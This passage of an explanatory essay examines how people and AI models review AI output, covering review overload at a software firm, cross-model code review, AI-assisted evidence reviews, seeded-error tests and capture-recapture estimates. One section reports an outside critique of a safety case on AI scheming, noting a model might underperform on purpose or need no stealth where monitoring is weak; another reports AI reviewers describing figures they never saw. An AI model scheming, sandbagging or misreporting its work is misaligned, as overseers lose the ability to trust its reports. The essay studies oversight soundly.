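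That is encouraging, but the lower end of the interval is a very small benefit, and the trial can't show which of the two additions helped. The traffic light was in effect a panel of AI reviewers, which may detect errors that a researcher planted more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could make the physician more confident in it. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would test this directly.

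### When output doubles

The physicians had about twelve minutes per case. Reviewers of AI output often have less, because the generator works faster than they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a developer merges into the main code if it is approved. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

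Output did double, with monthly pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026 (2.09 times the starting level). This figure counts all pull requests developers wrote, merged or not, and covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. The company's chosen measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the company turned to AI reviewers to make up the difference.

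| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

If the shares and the total volume have the same starting point, people wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer would have had to read about three and a half times as many lines to cover everything.

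Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that, between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code fell by 64% for pull requests with signs of AI use and by 54% for the others. These declines could reflect longer pull requests with more routine code, so they are only suggestive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

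Some AI researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

A small calculation shows how quickly this weakens a review. Suppose a reviewer reads a share *g* of the outputs properly, approves the rest unread, and has a false acceptance rate of f₀ on those they read. Their overall rate is

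f = g·f₀ + (1 − g)

The strict reviewer from the earlier example passes 20% of wrong outputs. If that reviewer has time to read only half of the outputs and approves the rest unread, *f* rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5, or 60%, which is the lax reviewer's rate. The reviewer's skill and standards haven't changed, and the approvals look the same as before.

### What merge and revert rates can show

The company's usual measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair, because developers would probably have reversed more of the new code if it had been breaking the product every day.

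The merge rate is a poor measure of how well people reviewed the code, because it depends on both the quality of the submissions and the strictness of the reviewers. In both of these invented cases, reviewers approve 850 of 1,000 pull requests.

| | Good submissions, stricter review | Worse submissions, laxer review |
|---|---|---|
| Right pull requests merged | 810 of 900 | 675 of 750 |
| Wrong pull requests merged | 40 of 100 | 175 of 250 |
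| Merge rate | 85% | 85% |
| Share of merged code that is wrong | 5% | 21% |

Revert rates are more informative because they depend on what happens after the merge, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, and the revert rate could fall as quality gets worse. Developers may also fix a fault with a new pull request instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither rate would show slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

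The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Reviewers' load might have grown less at a company where AI raised output less.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their design must let overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse an output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. The invoice memo would not normally count as high-risk.

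The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope.

Article 14 thus gives overseers the power to overrule a system and partly grants several of the other powers. It does not limit how many outputs one person may oversee. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) objects that such rules assume people can scrutinise everything they approve, regardless of volume, and argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. The rise in uncommented approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied fits this argument, though some of those reviewers may have read the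 code carefully and found nothing to say.

Knowing about over-reliance also only weakly protects reviewers against it. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training. An employer who wants to do more than comply could cap the number of outputs each reviewer checks, or have reviewers record a judgment before seeing the system's answer, as the pathology experts did.

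### What a signature shows

A signature shows that someone accepted responsibility for an output, but not that they opened the records. An approval looks the same whether the review took an hour or five seconds.

Responsibility may make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a company can also use a signature to make someone answerable for a system they had no chance to understand. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer who must sign 200 memos a day is in that position.

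A record of the reviewer's work is better evidence of a review. The reviewer of the invoice memo could record which contracts they read, which payments they traced in the ledger, and what they found when they compared the two offices. The company's systems can confirm whether they opened those files, the same test Smyth and colleagues applied to AI agents. This check can prove that a reviewer skipped a file, but not that they read it carefully.

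Another option is to ask people to explain what they approved. In a comprehension audit, outside experts choose a piece of research or software and, at short notice, question the staff responsible for it. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. For each important part, there must be at least one person who can explain it and who understood it when they approved it. If the staff fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they understand what they couldn't explain. The proposal rules out disciplining staff for failing, so that they have less reason to bluff.

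The auditors need to examine only a random sample, and its size is calculated the same way as for random tests of a program. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so the method is much better at revealing widespread careless approval than an occasional lapse.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading needs practical testing. They designed the audits for the people who direct the work, and an independent reviewer would have to answer different questions. An analyst could explain every step of the invoice memo, including why the count starts at approval, and still be wrong about the contract, so a reviewer should be able to say which clause they compared the memo with.

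## How are the three arranged in practice, and how is the review itself tested?

A reviewer can compare the invoice memo with the right clause only if somebody has decided which contracts govern it. That should happen before anyone reads the memo, because the order of the steps affects what a review can find. For the memo, a good order would be:

1. The finance director fixes the specification by writing down which contracts define "late" and what decision the memo will inform. If the director does this after reading the memo, its 4% could influence the choice of definition.
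2. Someone freezes the output by saving a copy that neither the AI nor its users can change. Otherwise the reviewer may approve a version that no longer exists.
3. The reviewer calculates the late share from the ledger and the contracts before seeing the AI's figure. A reviewer who has already read 4% could easily stop at a number close to it.
4. The reviewer compares the two answers. The gap between 12.5% and 4% is specific enough to investigate, and it leads to the wrong definition and the missing records.
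5. The reviewer tests the contrary case by looking up the southern office's figures. The reviewer and the AI could agree on every number and still be wrong about the cause.
6. Someone with no stake in the policy decides whether to release the memo, correct it or hold it.
7. The reviewer records any disagreement, including objections that the decision-maker overruled. If the policy later does nothing for the southern office, the company can see whether anyone had predicted that.

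Companies in regulated industries already begin with a specification. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the research company IQVIA, proposes a way to validate AI agents in drug development. The process starts with a written statement of who will use the agent, what data it may use, what it must not do, which decisions it will influence and when it must hand over to a person.

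One of their examples shows why it matters that a reviewer knows what decision the output will inform. An agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial might read the trial's requirements correctly and retrieve the right enrolment history, but lose the data on each hospital's current capacity when one component hands its work to the next. Every component could then pass its own check even though the ranking is misleading. A reviewer who knew that the ranking would determine where the trial opened would have a reason to ask about capacity.

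The third step usually takes the most effort, because the reviewer has to redo part of the work. It does not fully protect the reviewer's judgment. The pathology experts who recorded an estimate before seeing the AI's still sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers could count those changes only because they had the first estimates. With a first estimate on record, a reviewer who moved from 12.5% to 4% would likewise have to explain why. For a long report, the reviewer can limit this step to the figures and conclusions that the decision depends on.

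### One model writes the code and another reviews it

The protocol taught in the UT Austin slides *Models should verify each other* follows much of this order. Their example is an online service with several client companies. The service keeps recent data in a temporary store called a cache, and users at different companies can share an entry if they have the same user number. A coding agent changes how the cache labels its entries, adds a test, runs all the tests and declares the fix correct.

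Under the protocol, a model from another developer then reviews the change in a new session. Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's work. The reviewer gets a recorded copy of the change, a review instruction with the acceptance criteria, and read-only access to the current code. It doesn't get the first agent's diagnosis, which could steer it towards the same conclusion. Because it cannot edit the code, it has to report faults rather than quietly repair them.

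The reviewer numbers its findings and marks each as a blocker, an improvement or a minor point. The agent that wrote the code must answer every finding exactly once, so it cannot skip an awkward one. It can also dispute a finding with evidence. In the example, the reviewer asks for a test in which users at two companies have the same number. The agent replies that such a test already exists and that it fails on the old code. The failure matters because a test that passed on both versions would not show that the fix worked. The reviewer checks the reply in the next round.

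The agent and the reviewer have a limited number of rounds. If a blocker remains after the last one, they stop, and a person gets the exact point of disagreement. Reaching the limit does not count as approval, so the agent cannot get a change through by repeating itself until the rounds run out. A person also decides what to do if the reviewer objects to the goal of the change.

The weakest part is the specification. The agent in the example writes its own test, and the review instruction comes from the workspace that the agent controls. The protocol copies the instruction at the start of a round, which stops the agent from changing it midway but not from writing it badly. A team could fix this by having a person write the acceptance tests before the agent starts and denying the agent permission to edit them. The reviewer would then have a specification to check against as well as a fresh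 view of the code. The slides are teaching material and include no measurements of how many faults the protocol catches.

### AI earns its role in an evidence review

A systematic review gathers and assesses the studies on a question, using methods that the researchers set out in advance. Researchers increasingly use AI to find papers, screen them and extract their results. Cochrane, which is known for its reviews of health research, lists its expectations for this in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*. Researchers remain responsible for the review. They must report their use of AI in full, keep it under human oversight, and be able to show that it will not compromise the review's rigour.

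Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, propose detailed guidelines for doing this. Before the work begins, the research team writes the question, the criteria for including a study and a plan for using AI. The plan names the model and version, the task, the test it must pass and the conditions for stopping. If the team changes the plan later, it dates and justifies the change. AI can help find ambiguities in the criteria, but the team writes the final wording.

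Before AI screens any papers for the real review, the team tries it on a sample that people have labelled. The sample contains papers that the review must include, papers that clearly don't belong, and borderline cases. People judge the sample without seeing some or all of the AI's answers, and the team then compares the two sets of decisions. The result determines what the AI may do:

- At the lowest level of trust, it only ranks papers for people to read.
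- At the next level, it can recommend excluding papers, but a person checks each exclusion.
- In reviews that will inform medical guidelines or other important decisions, it can act as a second reviewer or help to sort the papers, but should not exclude any on its own unless the team has evidence from the same field to justify it.

The team repeats the test if the model, prompt, criteria or collection of papers changes substantially. Moghaddam and Alipour put the burden of proof on those who want to use AI, so a colleague who objects doesn't have to show that it will fail.

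The amount of checking also depends on how the team will use each piece of information. AI can fill in a study's country, subject to a quick check, but a person must compare every number used in the combined results with the original paper. One cited evaluation of data extraction from clinical trials found accuracy as low as 24% to 56% for values such as means and standard deviations, depending on the model and the variable. Another found that ChatGPT-4o was good enough to serve as a second reader alongside a person, but not as the only reader.

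The guidelines also include a ledger of the AI's important failures, such as a missed paper or an invented result. The ledger is more useful than a statement that people supervised the AI, because a reader can see which mistakes those people caught and whether the same ones kept happening.

Moghaddam and Alipour developed the ARISMA guidelines from published research and discussed a draft with 21 researchers and information specialists. That makes the guidelines more practical, but it doesn't show that teams who follow them make fewer mistakes. Moghaddam and Alipour also suggest that a team can place more confidence in an answer when two models agree, with people resolving any disagreements. But models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, so people should check a sample of the agreements too.

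### Six outsiders examine a safety case

The third arrangement concerns a safety case, which is a structured argument, written by people and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both a high level of stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

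Six outside reviewers assessed this argument and published their findings in April 2026. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

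Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's opinion would shape the others'. They then worked out together how the model might cause harm. Two of them examined the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team also developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model. At the end, they reread their first notes to see what they had dropped and found several points they could have taken further, including the fact that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

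The reviewers' most basic criticism was that the specification was incomplete. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so they had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. The company also said the case covered "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether that meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

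The reviewers then looked for examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost the UK alone more than $2 billion. In 2012, a faulty software release led the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the losses exceeded $460 million. The CrowdStrike crash is a strong counterexample. Knight Capital's losses fall well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, though they show how much damage a single bad change can do.

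They also thought the company had generalised too far from its tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results were moderate evidence that it lacked the necessary stealth on the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked that stealth in real use. It might have performed badly on purpose, for example, or might do better with other tools. The objections in two of the counter-cases were that the company relied too heavily on human oversight, and that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it.

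Some of these criticisms depend on what the safety case was for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for that or meant it as research. Bloomfield also co-wrote Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied, so criticisms that the safety case departs from that method are weaker than criticisms that point to a missing definition or a counterexample. The reviewers praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing it, which made their work possible.

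The reviewers describe no power to delay or stop the use of the model, and their review came too late to do either. It appeared 11 months after the safety case, which claimed to cover only immediate successors within four months. The reviewers noticed major gaps on their first reading. They say that with closer contact with the company, they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing information, instead of spending months reconstructing what the company might have meant.

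### Comparing the arrangements

| | Who holds the specification | Who fetches the evidence | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, UT Austin | It comes from the coding agent's workspace, unless a person writes the tests first | The reviewing model reads the recorded change and the current code | The reviewer can raise a blocker, and a person decides if it survives the last round |
| Evidence review, Moghaddam and Alipour | The research team, in a plan written before the work starts | AI helps with the search, and people check the important numbers in the original papers | The research team, which can overrule the AI or stop using it |
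| Safety case, Barrett and colleagues | Google DeepMind wrote the claim, and the reviewers had to define "severe harm" | Google DeepMind ran the tests, and the reviewers searched for counterexamples | The review team had no blocking power |

The outside reviewers of the safety case were the most independent but had the least power. They had the expertise and objectivity needed for what US bank supervisors call effective challenge, but no reliable way to bring about changes. The research team in an evidence review has plenty of power but is less independent, because it chose to use the AI and benefits if the work goes faster. One remedy is to let a colleague outside the team see the results of the first test and decide how much the AI may do.

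The software protocol takes the least work of the three, so it is practical for every change. Four months of expert work would be far too much for an invoice memo but could be reasonable for a model that thousands of people will use. A company could use a fresh model to review all its ordinary outputs, ask a person to check those that feed into important decisions, and keep outside teams for the few whose failure would be hard to reverse.

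### Independent verification organisations

Several US states want outside bodies to do some of this work. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain that AI companies largely control outside evaluations because they either invite the evaluators or hire and pay them. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be financially independent of those companies without burdening taxpayers. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in how the evaluation market develops.

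California passed the first US law to classify and regulate IVOs, SB 813, in September 2026. Organisations that want to act as IVOs must have official status by 2028, which they can apply for by demonstrating their expertise, independence and methods to the state's Government Operations Agency. The law does not require any AI company to hire an IVO. From 2028, however, Illinois will require the largest developers to get a yearly outside audit of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A federal bill introduced in July would require an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months.

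Certifying a company would reveal little about whether a particular output is right. Kalkar and colleagues argue that even an IVO's finding should apply only to a stated version of a defined service, for stated uses, and should not extend automatically to the developer's other products or to a new setting. A good assessment could help a buyer estimate *r*, the share of a system's outputs that are right. But if *r* is 95%, one output in 20 is wrong, and the certificate does not show which. Even if an IVO had approved the AI that wrote the invoice memo, someone would still need to check the memo against the contracts.

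### Planting errors to test the reviewer

An organisation also needs to know how well its own reviewers perform. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that a company must validate along with the rest of the workflow. Under their approach, a company cannot give an agent a lower initial risk rating simply because a person will review its work.

The most direct test is to plant known mistakes, or seeded errors, in some outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. The reviewers should not know which outputs contain them. They should also get untouched outputs already confirmed to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. Counting how many outputs of each kind the reviewers pass gives estimates of the false acceptance rate *f* and of *s*, the share of right outputs that pass. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the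 seeded errors and remove them before release, or the test could itself add errors to the released outputs.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used this method to test AI reviewers of research papers. He chose papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, because their deadline fell after the two models' training data ended. He inserted 145 errors into 55 of them. One altered abstract claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times where the results gave 2.25. Other errors reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in each paper so that a careful reader could detect the mistake.

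Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. Also telling them to check the abstract against the results, and the text against the figures, raised this to 22.2%.

| Model and input | Ordinary request | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral, text only | 18% | 25% |
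| Pixtral, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

The instruction is easy to add and clearly helped, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. If a reviewer missed 78% of wrong outputs and never rejected a right one, a pass would multiply the odds that an output is right by 1/0.78, or about 1.3. That would raise an 80% chance of being right to 84%.

With an ordinary request, both models found fewer errors when they could see the figures, yet gave the papers higher scores. About half the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had never received, so a comment about a figure was not reliable evidence that the model had seen it.

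The scores were also a poor guide to quality. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. Alharbi also had Qwen make the final editorial decision from two reviews and the full paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. That rule probably accepted nearly everything, since the average was at least 7 in every group.

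Both models are old, so the results do not show how well current leading models would do. The results also lack a human comparison, because the conference's reviewers read the papers without the planted errors. Alharbi tried the checking instruction only on papers with planted errors, so the test could not show whether it also leads to more false objections to sound papers.

Pixtral had too many roles in the experiment. It proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether each review had found an error, which could have helped it score higher than Qwen. Alharbi checked 63 of its judgments himself and agreed with 92.1%. That is fairly good, but an 8% error rate in the judgments could make a large difference when the models found only 12% of the errors.

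The type of error mattered more than the instruction. With an ordinary request, Pixtral found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. It found 20% to 36% of the contradictory numbers and none of the reversed trends. A company that tested Pixtral on only one type of error could overrate or underrate it as a reviewer, depending on the type. The seeded errors therefore need to resemble the generator's mistakes. The company's record of faults found after release is a good source of examples, though it leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

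### Thirty out of thirty

A fairly careless reviewer can catch all 30 seeded errors in a test by luck. If the true miss rate is 9.5%, the chance of catching all 30 is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only miss rates above about 10%. The calculation is the same as for a program that passes random tests. For larger tests in which the reviewer catches every error, dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

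| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A few misses quickly raise the upper limit on a reviewer's true miss rate. A reviewer who catches 27 of 30 errors appears to miss 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%.

A perfect score on a test of 30 errors is consistent with a miss rate of either 1% or 9.5%, and the difference matters if a company handles many outputs. If 80% of the outputs are right and the reviewer passes 95% of those, one passed output in 41 is wrong at a miss rate of 9.5%, compared with one in 381 at 1%.

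The same caution applies when AI discards material on a large scale. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a policy review in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. In the final test, the estimated rate of false exclusions was zero, with an upper limit of 5%. If that rate is the share of excluded articles that belonged in the review, up to about 2,090 relevant articles could have been lost, more than the 1,738 left for people to read. The actual number may well have been close to zero, but the test was too small to show that.

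The table's figures also hold only if the errors are varied and resemble real ones. If all 30 are wrong digits, the test is closer to one trial than to 30, and a perfect score doesn't show whether reviewers would catch wrong definitions. The people who checked emissions figures caught most slips such as wrong digits but missed most errors of definition.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

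Seeded errors measure how well a reviewer performs, but a company may also want to know how many real errors remain in a particular output. Capture-recapture can estimate this from the work of two reviewers. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch are marked, they infer that the first catch was about half of all the fish.

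For errors, let *n₁* and *n₂* be the numbers that two reviewers find separately, and *b* the number found by both. The estimated total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / b

Song's comparison of AI reviewers can be used to test the method because Song planted a known number of errors, 150. In one run, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors.

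The estimate of about 102 errors is 48 below the true total of 150. The two models had found 85 different errors between them, so the estimate implies that only about 17 were left, when there were actually 65. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the usual 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 88 to 115.

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
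| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

The method assumes that GPT-5.4 is as likely to find an error that Claude missed as one that Claude found. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude found, or 62.5%. If it had found the same share of all errors, the 64 it found would imply a total of 102. But it found only 29 of the 94 errors that Claude missed, or 31%. Most of the errors that were hard for Claude were also hard for GPT-5.4, so the overlap made GPT-5.4 look more thorough than it was. With real outputs, a company never sees the 65 errors that both models missed, so it has no direct way to notice the problem.

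If both reviewers find the same share *p* of errors and their error correlation is ρ, the estimate tends towards this fraction of the true total:

p / (p + ρ(1 − p))

With *p* at 40% and ρ at 0.31, close to the values for Claude and GPT-5.4, the estimate is 68% of the true total, or 102 out of 150. At the same correlation, two reviewers who each find 80% of the errors would give an estimate of 93% of the true total. If each finds 12%, the average in Alharbi's audit with an ordinary request, the estimate falls to less than a third. The method is therefore least reliable when the reviewers are weak and most errors remain.

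An extreme blind spot would produce the same result. Suppose 48 of the 150 errors were invisible to both models, and the models detected errors among the other 102 independently. The expected overlap would again be 35. The formula would correctly count the 102 visible errors but leave out the other 48, and no amount of further searching by the same two models would reveal the difference.

Reviewers who use different methods can cause the opposite mistake, an overestimate. In the earlier example, recalculation and comparison with the contracts each missed 20% of errors, but only 1.75% were missed by both. With 100 errors, each method would find 80 and about 62 would be found by both, so the formula would give an estimate of 104. That small overestimate does much less harm than overlooking a third of the errors.

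Two AI reviewers are more likely to share blind spots, so a company should treat their estimate of the remaining errors as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but the company shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low. It can also have the same two reviewers check outputs with seeded errors and count how many both miss, which shows how far their shared blind spots distort the estimate.
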